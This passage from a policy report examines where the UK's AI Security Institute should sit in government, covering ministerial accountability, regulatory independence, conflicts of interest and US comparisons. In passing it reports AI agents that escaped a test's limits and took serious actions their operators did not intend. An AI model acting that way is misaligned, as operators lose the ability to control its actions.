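Some of the closures that followed did little for answerability. Ministers decided to absorb the Valuation Office Agency and the UK Space Agency, but both were executive agencies and so were already legally part of a department. The Valuation Office Agency moved into HM Revenue and Customs, which is not headed by a minister. The UK Space Agency was due to join the science department by April 2026, and three months later Burnham announced the end of that department.

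### What happened when the Border Agency moved in-house

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, made a similar change to immigration control in 2013, long enough ago to judge the results. She abolished the UK Border Agency, an executive agency of the Home Office, and brought its work into the main department. She told MPs that keeping the agency at a distance from ministers had created a "closed, secretive and defensive culture".

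Five years later, journalists exposed the Windrush scandal. The Home Office had treated people as illegal immigrants even though they had come legally from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries decades earlier. Some lost their jobs or homes, and the Home Office detained or deported others. In April 2018 Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, told a select committee that her department had no targets for removing people from the country. Leaked documents showed that it did, and she resigned within days.

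Rudd had no agency to blame and lost her post, so the in-house arrangement did have a consequence for a minister. But she resigned for giving MPs wrong information, and a Cabinet Office inquiry later found that her officials had not supported her properly. Ministers had been in direct charge for five years while the department harmed people, and MPs learned how serious the problem was only through newspapers. Moving the work in-house made it easier to punish a minister once the facts were public, but it did not bring the facts out sooner. This is a poor precedent for AI testing, because a test can reveal a danger before it has harmed anyone who might contact a journalist.

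### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An arm's-length body has set levels of acceptable risk in Britain before. In 1987, the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish the risks it thought people should have to tolerate. The executive did so in 1988 and revised its guidance in 1992. It suggested that a worker should not ordinarily face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the job each year, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public living near a large industrial plant. It treated a risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

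No Act contained these figures, yet inspectors and companies used them for decades. So in practice, people other than ministers can make such choices. Parliament could have overruled the executive, and by not doing so it gave the figures some democratic support, but no MP had to vote for them.

Frontier AI is a harder case because nuclear inspectors could draw on records of component failures and industrial accidents, but nobody has comparable records for a model that might help design a weapon or escape its developer's control. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are, so a limit would depend more on how cautious the decision-maker wanted to be. This strengthens the case for an elected politician to set it.

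The same reasoning does not extend to measuring what a model can do. Whether a model can break into a company's network is a factual question, and winning an election does not make a minister better able to answer it. The earlier decision about which dangers to test for is political. Kyle made such a decision in 2025 when he left bias to other parts of his department, and MPs could reasonably expect him to defend it.

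### Voters and changes of minister

A general election lets voters judge a government's whole record, and few will vote mainly on how it tests AI models. Elections also happen less often than changes of minister. Since Sunak's government announced the original taskforce in April 2023, the UK has had three Prime Ministers and one general election, with Burnham replacing Starmer between elections.

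A new minister can answer for current policy but may know little about earlier decisions. When Onwurah asked Narayan in February 2026 why the AI Safety Institute had changed its name, he said the decision "preceded me" and he would mostly be passing on second-hand information. Kyle, who had made the decision only a year before, was still an MP but no longer had to explain it to a committee as the responsible minister.

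A minister near the end of a government can say little about future policy either. On 8 July 2026, Byrne asked Narayan how AI policy should change over the rest of the Parliament, and mentioned a press report that the incoming Prime Minister's team disliked the existing reliance on American technology. Narayan asked to be forgiven for concentrating on the present, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). That was a proper answer, since he did not know whether he would keep his job, but MPs learned nothing from it about the policy AISI would soon be working under.

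Responsibility for AI was also split across departments. At the February hearing, Onwurah asked who made sure that departments used AI ethically. Narayan said that each department was responsible for its own use and that another minister oversaw the unit that wrote common standards. He did not know what powers the unit had to enforce them, because the unit was outside his portfolio. He also could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked for gaps in their rules on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned a minister for AI but could not get answers about much of the government's work on AI.

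Narayan's promotion has since given him more authority, but he now works across two departments, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, while Byrne's committee is responsible for examining the business department.

The chain from minister to Parliament has worked better on some occasions. On 4 September 2026, Onwurah wrote to Narayan for an update on several matters, including OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) gave MPs a written account of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. It covered incidents that AISI itself had reported, and included AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models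 could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. MPs had a named minister to ask and he gave them useful information, although he chose which incidents to describe and in how much detail.

He was less forthcoming about policy. Byrne wrote to him on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, confirming that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before and enclosing an article he had written for *The Times*. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

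### Officials who speak for the minister

MPs who cannot get an answer from a minister can question officials instead. But under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, first drafted in 1980, civil servants who give evidence to select committees speak on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. They may give facts and explain government policy, but they should not reveal what they advised ministers or offer a personal view on a politically disputed question. The minister normally chooses which official attends. A committee can insist on a particular person, but that person still has to follow the minister's instructions about what to say.

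Parliament has never approved these rules. In 1997, though, both Houses passed resolutions that require ministers to be as open as possible and to ask their officials to give committees accurate, truthful and full information. Officials must therefore not mislead MPs, but they can decline to answer.

Byrne's committee had trouble even arranging a meeting with AISI. It asked for one in July 2026, as part of its inquiry into AI and the workforce, and waited almost two months for confirmation. The date AISI proposed fell in the recess for party conferences, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026) told Henry de Zoete in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and sent a copy to Narayan. Burnham's reorganisation may explain part of the delay, but having a minister in charge had not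 given MPs prompt access to the institute.

De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October alongside Cat Little, the permanent head of the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a director general from the business department. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) includes no minister. As the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, Little could answer personally for its spending, but on policy all three officials spoke on behalf of ministers.

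According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne heard officials acknowledge at the hearing that ministers had not yet decided what to do or when to do it. Officials could properly say this because it described the state of government policy. But they could not say what they had recommended, whether ministers had rejected it or what was holding up the decision.

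The other witnesses had more freedom. Before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions the committee might ask, including whether the law should require safety testing before a model's release. Company representatives could give their employers' views on that, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who now worked elsewhere, could give his own. De Zoete, who runs the institute that does the testing, could only explain the government's position.

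The head of an arm's-length body can speak more openly. In 2023 Marcus Bokkerink promised peers that he would tell them if the Treasury ever tied the CMA's funding to a particular decision. De Zoete could not properly make the same promise about AISI, because what a civil servant and a minister say to each other about money is confidential unless the minister agrees to release it. MPs learned what AISI's directors had advised Burnham in November 2026 only because he chose to publish de Zoete and Burnikell's letter.

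### Derek Lewis and the Prison Service

The dismissal of Derek Lewis in 1995 counts against the claim that a minister cannot blame part of the department. Lewis, a businessman, became head of the Prison Service in 1993, when it became an executive agency. Under the agency's framework document, he managed prisons day to day, while the Home Secretary set policy and remained responsible to Parliament.

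In September 1994 six prisoners, five of them IRA members, escaped from the high-security unit at Whitemoor prison and were recaptured within hours. Four months later, three dangerous prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison and stayed free for five days. Michael Howard, the Home Secretary, asked a retired general, Sir John Learmont, to review prison security. Learmont reported serious failings at every level of the Prison Service. On 16 October 1995 Howard presented the report to the Commons and dismissed Derek Lewis, the service's director general.

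Howard argued that he answered for policy and Lewis for operations. He told MPs that Learmont had found no policy decision of his that caused the Parkhurst escape. Lewis replied that Howard had interfered in operations all along. Learmont's figures gave Lewis some support, as the Prison Service had sent ministers more than 1,000 documents in 83 working days, including 137 full submissions.

The two men also disagreed about John Marriott, the governor of Parkhurst. Howard wanted Lewis to suspend Marriott immediately, but Lewis preferred to move him to other duties. Lewis said that Howard had threatened to overrule him, which would have been direct interference in an operational decision. Howard denied that he had gone beyond advice and given an instruction.

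Labour forced a debate three days after the dismissal, but Howard had his party's support and stayed in office until the 1997 election. Lewis sued for wrongful dismissal and the Home Office settled. Ann Widdecombe, Howard's former prisons minister, publicly took Lewis's side in May 1997, when Howard was standing for the leadership of the Conservative Party. If Howard's defeat in that contest was a penalty for the affair, Conservative MPs imposed it while choosing a leader, 19 months after the dismissal.

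The Prison Service was legally part of the Home Office, so its officials' decisions counted as Howard's own, but he still separated his responsibility from theirs. He could decide afterwards where policy ended and operations began, because a decision about prison security often involved both. A minister could do the same with AISI. If its staff missed a dangerous capability in a model, the minister could claim to have set the right priorities and blame the directors for choosing the wrong tests.

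Ministers have also shifted blame to officials at the centre of a department, who, like AISI's directors, have no framework document giving them a separate area of responsibility. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Ministers abandoned the results after protests. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the permanent head of the Department for Education, would also leave, because the Prime Minister wanted new official leadership. Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, kept his job for another year.

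Ofqual is a non-ministerial department and Slater ran a ministerial one, but both officials left before the minister did. In 1956, Samuel Finer found only about 20 resignations under the convention of ministerial responsibility in the previous hundred years. He argued that whether a minister resigned depended mostly on the minister's willingness to go, the Prime Minister's attitude and the mood of the governing party. Moving a public body in or out of a department changes none of these factors.

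### Secret information and urgent decisions

AISI's place in government helps it work with secret material. A warning about a planned attack, for example, may depend on intelligence that few people can see. Civil servants already have security clearance, common rules on handling documents and a route to ministers.

Arm's-length bodies can also work with secrets if Parliament sets them up to do so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a statutory corporation, inspects security at civil nuclear sites, which requires it to know how those sites would resist an attack. A separate AI body could have cleared staff and a legal right to receive intelligence, but putting those arrangements in place would take time, and AISI already has them.

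The evidence on speed is weaker. Burnham was reading the AISI directors' letter to MPs the day after they wrote it, so information can reach the top of government quickly. Deciding what to do with it can still take a long time, as officials showed in October when they gave evidence about the lack of a decision on regulation.

A body outside a department can act fast if it already has the power. In March 2023, the Bank of England sold the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over the weekend after the parent bank failed in the United States. It consulted the Treasury, but it used powers that Parliament had given it in advance. In an AI emergency, a clear legal power and trained staff would probably matter more than which department employed the staff.

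### The defenders' replies

One reply from supporters of in-house bodies is that ministers can fix weaknesses in the chain of responsibility while keeping it intact. After the Lewis affair, Howard's successor, Jack Straw, went back to answering parliamentary questions about prisons himself, instead of often leaving them to the head of the agency. Ministers could likewise let AISI's directors give committees their own scientific judgement. But these arrangements last only as long as the minister wants them, so a minister with something to hide can end them just when MPs need them most.

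Another reply is that officials need confidentiality to give ministers candid advice. This is a good reason to protect policy advice, but it does not apply to test results. Officials may tell a minister privately that a plan is foolish, but may soften or withhold that criticism if they expect it to appear in a newspaper. A report that a model can help an amateur attack a power station is a finding about the model, and testers don't need privacy from MPs to report it honestly. Dangerous details must be kept from criminals, but a committee with security clearance could still review them.

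Defenders of in-house bodies have a stronger case when they compare them with arm's-length regulators. A minister can choose a regulator's chair, limit its budget and publish a steer, then say that the regulator made the decision. Williamson could blame Ofqual in 2020 because it was outside the education department. An arm's-length regulator can therefore make answerability worse if ministers influence it privately, whereas ministers at least can't use independence as an excuse when the body is in-house.

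Supporters of an in-house body can also argue that the public would blame ministers for a serious AI failure anyway. It seems unfair to hold ministers responsible for something they had no power to prevent, and they would have good reason to want that power beforehand. This is a strong argument for giving ministers some control over the rules and a power to act in emergencies, but a weaker one for letting them decide what a test report contains, because changing the report would not make the model safer.

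### Where the argument holds

The five claims have different force for an evaluator and for a regulator.

| Claim | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk is a political choice | Holds for the choice of what to test, but not for the findings | Holds for general limits, less so for single cases |
| Voters can remove the people in charge | Weak, because voters may never hear of a finding | Partly holds, because voters can see a ban or a licence |
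| One chain runs from official to minister to Parliament | Holds as far as the minister, then depends on what the minister releases | Holds if the minister must publish orders and reasons |
| A minister cannot pass on the blame | Fails | Fails |
| Secrets and urgent decisions move faster inside | Largely holds for secrets | Holds mainly in emergencies |

An evaluator inside government gains mainly practical advantages, especially access to intelligence. Being in-house does little to make it more answerable to Parliament. A legal duty to publish its findings would improve that more than a change of minister or department.

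The constitutional argument is better for a regulator, because its decisions affect outsiders who will notice them. A company ordered not to release its model could demand reasons and go to court. If a minister gave the order, MPs could question him or her about it the same week, as they questioned the Health Secretary about the first Covid-19 vaccine. MPs would find it much harder to discover that a minister had decided not to give an order, for instance because the developer was about to build a data centre in a marginal constituency.

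## What does independence from ministers gain, and what is the evidence?

The main argument for keeping ministers out of a regulator's decisions is that ministers have trouble keeping even sincere promises. A minister may announce strict rules for AI developers, then have good reason to relax them for a company about to make a large investment. Developers who expect this will take the rules less seriously from the start. A government can avoid the problem by giving the decision to someone who will not face the same temptation. Economists call a promise that others have reason to believe a credible commitment.

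### Why good promises fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build anyway, so the public pays for defences that would have been unnecessary if nobody had built there. This happens even though the government is well informed, free of corruption and chooses the best policy available at each stage.

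As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are hard to change. For example, Congress could pass rules for economic policy that take effect only after two years. This works best when legislators can write down in advance what should happen, which is hard to do for frontier AI because nobody can list every dangerous capability a future model might have.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to regulators. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he argued that elected politicians find it especially hard to make lasting promises, because they think about the next election and because one parliament cannot bind the next. They can make a promise more credible by giving the decision to a body whose aims differ from theirs. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he added that an agent who must follow a politician's directions cannot make that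 politician's promises more credible. On this reasoning, having officials exercise a licensing power in a minister's name does not make the minister's promises about licensing more credible.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that someone has the power to delay a model's release. A minister promises a six-month delay for any model that fails a safety test. The decisions then come in two stages:

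1. A developer decides whether to pay for thorough safety work. With the work, its model will pass the test. Without it, the model will fail.
2. If the model fails, the minister decides whether to enforce the delay. The developer also plans to build a data centre in the UK, but will build it abroad if the minister delays the model.

An on-time release is worth 100 to the developer and a delayed one 60. The safety work costs 20. The data centre is worth 50 to the public, and releasing an unsafe model causes expected harm of 30, which could be a small chance of a very large harm.

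| Outcome | Value to the developer | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work, release on time | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 |
| No safety work, delay enforced | 60 | 0 |
| No safety work, release on time | 100 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Once the model has failed, a minister who cares only about the public will allow its release, because the public gets 20 if it is released and 0 if it is blocked. The developer knows this, so it skips the safety work and gets 100 instead of 80. If the developer had believed the promise to block a failed model, it would have done the work to get 80 rather than 60, and the public would have received 50 instead of 20.

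If a regulator instead made the second decision and the law allowed it to consider only safety, it would enforce the delay. Knowing this, the developer would do the work, and the regulator would never have to act.

The regulator's independence does not have to be perfect. If the developer expects the delay to be enforced with probability *p*, skipping the safety work is worth 60*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 40*p*. That is less than the 80 it gets from doing the work whenever *p* is above one half. If ministers then forced out the regulator's head, as they did at the CMA, and the developer's estimate fell from 70% to 40%, it would stop doing the safety work even though the rules had not changed.

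The problem disappears if the expected harm is greater than 50, because the minister would then enforce the delay anyway. Independence therefore adds more when a danger is uncertain enough for a minister to discount than when it is obvious and severe. A minister who expected many similar decisions might also stand firm to protect a reputation for strictness. But that takes time in the job, and Peter Kyle was Technology Secretary for only 14 months.

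A regulator that ignores investment will also make some serious mistakes. If the test was faulty and the model's expected harm was really 5, the delay would leave the public worse off by 45.

AISI evaluates models but cannot delay their release, so the promise a minister might break is to publish its results. A minister could sincerely promise to publish bad results, then be tempted to withhold them if they arrived in the week the developer was due to announce a new data centre.

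### Promoter, customer and overseer

The UK government is trying to attract the developers whose models AISI tests, and it also buys their products. Kyle announced AISI's new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, in which ministers said that a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". That purpose puts the institute in an awkward position when a test gives people a reason to be less confident.

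Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) the day before. In it, DSIT, the science department, planned to explore how Anthropic's tools could help people use government services. The same short document covered AISI's research with Anthropic on the risks of the company's systems.

DSIT made similar agreements with OpenAI (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, 2025) and Google (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, 2025). None of the three is legally binding.

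| Developer and date | Public services and growth | AISI's part | Terms on government purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | AI tools for government services; support for start-ups | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | No effect on future purchasing decisions |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Use of AI across government; possible part in AI Growth Zones | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | No effect on future purchasing decisions |
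| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | A "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum | Priority technical access to frontier models | No advantage or disadvantage in bids; no intention to create a conflict of interest in purchasing |

The department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK that would start by helping people find work. In its announcement, Anthropic cited its testing with AISI as one reason to trust its Claude models in public services.

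The government invests in AI companies too. Its AI action plan led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in 2026, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

If AISI found a serious flaw in Claude, publishing it could embarrass the government as a customer and strain a partnership that a minister had signed. No public evidence shows that these interests have affected any of AISI's findings. But of the three agreements, only Google's mentions conflicts of interest, and it covers conflicts in purchasing, not those that arise when a government tests a model while seeking closer ties with the company that made it.

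Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. In a statement on AISI's renaming, she warned against superficial checks on AI for defence. She wanted safety evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

The government could reply that these partnerships help AISI, because a company that wants public contracts has more reason to share its models. As a customer, the government also has its own interest in finding flaws. However, Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026 despite the agreement with the company. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

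### Does legal independence work in practice?

Researchers first needed a way to measure independence. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, built the best-known index in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002). It has 21 questions in five groups:

- the position of the regulator's head
- the position of its board members
- its relationship with government and parliament
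- its control over its money and organisation
- its powers to regulate

Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and the index averages the scores. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Gilardi compared regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. Governments tended to give more independence where they most needed investors to believe them, as in utilities they had recently opened to competition. This supports Majone's explanation of why governments create independent regulators, but does not show that the regulators behave independently.

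The index measures only what the law provides. On its dismissal question, a head scores 0.67 if ministers can remove them only for reasons unrelated to policy. The CMA's chair would have scored the same before and after ministers pushed Marcus Bokkerink out, because the law had not changed.

In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether legal independence predicts actual independence. They used the turnover of agency heads as a sign of political influence, since a head who leaves soon after a change of government has probably lost the new ministers' support. Regulators with more legal protection were more independent by this measure. However, the measure can miss influence over heads who do what ministers want, because ministers have no need to replace them.

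Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. This result is less encouraging, but the two studies are compatible, because a law can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

Ministers who lose control over a regulator may try to regain it through appointments. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence a regulator had, the more likely these jobs were to go to people with ties to a governing party. He did not show that these people then favoured their party. Even so, a law that protects the head of an AI regulator from dismissal gives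 ministers a stronger reason to choose an ally.

Pressure can also work on people who are hard to dismiss. For *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used records of meetings and calls between US presidents and central bank officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's push for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify which contacts amounted to pressure. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by more than 8%.

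### Does it lead to better decisions?

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Koop and Hanretty compared national competition authorities using experts' ratings of how well each one did its job. Authorities with more legal independence from politicians had better ratings. Formal duties to account to politicians made no clear difference to the ratings.

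This result suggests that governments don't have to choose between independence and accountability, and that Parliament could require an AI regulator to publish reports and appear before MPs without making its decisions worse. It gives less support to the view that such duties would improve the decisions. The ratings are also the opinions of competition specialists, who may prefer authorities that leave competition policy to specialists.

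A study of telephone companies is closer to the AI problem, because the governments it covered had money at stake. In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman examined the 15 countries then in the European Union, from 1997 to 2003. New companies had to pay the old national operator to connect calls to its network, and regulators influenced the price. The price was higher where the state owned more of the old operator, which suggests governments were protecting their own investment. More independent regulators reduced this effect.

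### How far the results apply to AI

All these studies compare countries or regulators that differ in many other ways. Governments that respect the law may be more willing both to create independent regulators and to leave them alone, so the studies cannot prove that legal protection causes better behaviour.

Ministers also tend to face opposite temptations in utility and AI regulation. Once a company has built a water or electricity network, it cannot move it, so a minister may be tempted to win votes by forcing down its prices. An independent regulator reassures investors that this will not happen. A frontier AI developer can still build its next data centre elsewhere, so a minister is more likely to be too generous to it. Evidence that independence encourages investment in utilities is therefore little help in judging whether it would make AI regulation stricter. Edwards and Waverman's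 result is more useful because it concerns favouritism, although the UK government does not own a large share of any leading AI developer.

Success is also harder to measure in AI. Researchers can track telephone charges every month, but a regulator meant to prevent a rare disaster could do badly for years before anyone noticed. Competition experts had decades of cases to base their ratings on, while nobody has a comparable record for judging a frontier AI regulator, and AISI has no binding decisions to rate.

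Legal protection makes political interference less likely but does not rule it out. This finding probably transfers best to AI regulators, because it does not depend much on what a regulator regulates. The idea that independent AI regulators would make better decisions is still a guess, though evidence from competition authorities makes it a reasonable one.

### The chair of ARIA and industry influence

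Critics worry that regulators independent of ministers will fall under the influence of companies instead. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot of money at stake have more reason to organise than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

In September 2026 a dispute over the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) showed that a body at arm's length from ministers can still be close to companies. ARIA is an arm's-length body that funds high-risk science and does not test or regulate AI models. Matt Clifford had chaired it since 2022. He had also advised Keir Starmer on AI and written the government's AI action plan.

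On 2 September it became public that Anthropic had appointed Clifford managing director of international affairs. The job involved dealing with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), and Clifford meant to remain ARIA's chair. Anthropic maintained that the two roles did not conflict (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

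The government had already approved the arrangement. Chris McDonald, the science minister, later told MPs that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August with the department's interim permanent secretary (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would take no part in ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company.

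MPs thought this was inadequate. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah told Kanishka Narayan that the two jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". She pointed out that much of ARIA's research was related to AI or used it. Two days later, Clifford decided to leave ARIA. He said he chose to go so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work but, as Stan notes, *The Guardian* reported that MPs had forced him out.

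Liam Byrne then asked the business department to publish its assessment of the conflict and say whether it would review the rules on moves to technology companies. He also complained, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November, under stricter safeguards, while the department looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. Clifford also had to stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might indirectly benefit Anthropic disproportionately. McDonald asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest, but did not answer Onwurah's question whether some conflicts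 are too serious to manage by standing aside.

That question would be pressing for an AI regulator because the industry has so few leading developers that a decision about one usually helps or harms the others. A chair who worked for Anthropic would have to stand aside from decisions about OpenAI and Google too, and would have little left to do.

The dispute does not show that an in-house body would have been safer, because officials in a department approved the original arrangement, and ministers tightened it after two select committees had publicised it. Politicians also move to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI's predecessor as Prime Minister, sought approval in 2025 to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to *Business appointment application* (2025) by ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs.

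Funding can also create dependence. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), ministers promised £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million between them in computing, model credits, access and technical support. The lab will also research biological risks that AI itself makes worse, so its scientists could have to report that a backer's model is dangerous.

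Parliament can deal with some of this directly. It could ban the head of an AI regulator from working for a developer or owning shares in one while in office, require a waiting period before joining one after leaving, and fund the regulator from taxes or a compulsory levy. These rules would be just as useful for an evaluator inside a department.

### Secrets and public priorities

Another objection is that a separate body would lose access to secret information, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation already handles such information. Ministers evidently expect an independent organisation to be able to do so too, since the AI Biosecurity Lab is due to join the Ministry of Defence's scientists in a national programme. It is not yet clear how much secret material the lab will receive.

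Independence from ministers can also let a body resist the public. Its experts might concentrate on the risks that interest them most, such as a model escaping human control, and neglect those that voters care about more, such as fraud or discrimination. Majone's answer was that governments should give independent bodies only problems where a better decision can benefit nearly everyone, and leave elected politicians to decide who gains at whose expense.

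AI regulation involves both kinds of decision. In the worked example, ministers could publish a general limit on expected harm before anyone knew which developer would exceed it, and leave the regulator to apply it. Ministers could still change the limit if voters disliked the results, but only openly and for every developer.

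## Where do other governments place their AI institutes and regulators?

The United States and the European Union both keep their main AI oversight body inside the executive. The American body tests models and, like AISI, cannot compel anyone. The EU body can investigate developers and prepare fines against them. Most other governments with an AI institute have put it in a ministry or a public research organisation, and almost none has given it any power over companies.

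### The US centre in the Commerce Department

In November 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named its senior staff, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Congress had passed no law to create the institute, so it had no say in these appointments.

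Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had the same freedom to change the US institute. In June 2025, four months after Peter Kyle renamed AISI, Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research.

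A NIST (2026) presentation lists CAISI's five areas of focus as of March 2026: spreading the use of AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely and protecting US systems from adversaries. The first two give CAISI itself the job of promoting the industry, whereas AISI shares a department with officials who do that. CAISI's staff could therefore find a flaw in a product that they are also supposed to help sell abroad.

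CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In a 2026 executive order, Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Officials would also develop classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models the scheme covered. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that these provisions must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

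A voluntary scheme can still influence companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, agreed when the White House asked them to withhold models from AISI. But that pressure came from the President's staff, and a small testing centre like CAISI could not have applied it alone. Congress appropriated no more than $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year.

### Three heads in four months

CAISI's director has no fixed term and no legal protection from dismissal. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, for the post, but he lost it almost at once. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by MeriTalk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from sources, in which the department selected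 someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

The replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, became acting head, and the department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks.

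The Senate had confirmed Raman as head of NIST, so for a time CAISI had a leader whom senators had examined in public, although for a different job. They had no chance to examine Burns or Fall. If the *Post*'s account is right, the White House removed the head of a testing body because of a past employer. That could be a reasonable precaution against a conflict of interest or a way of punishing a company the White House disliked, and nobody was required to tell Congress which it was.

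Responsibility for AI has since spread further. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

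### Attempts to put the centre into law

CAISI has survived a change of president, but Congress still hasn't authorised it, according to FedScoop. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so in 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but a few Republican senators objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Young and Cantwell tried again in February 2026.

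Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 18 June. The bill would write the centre into law, change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

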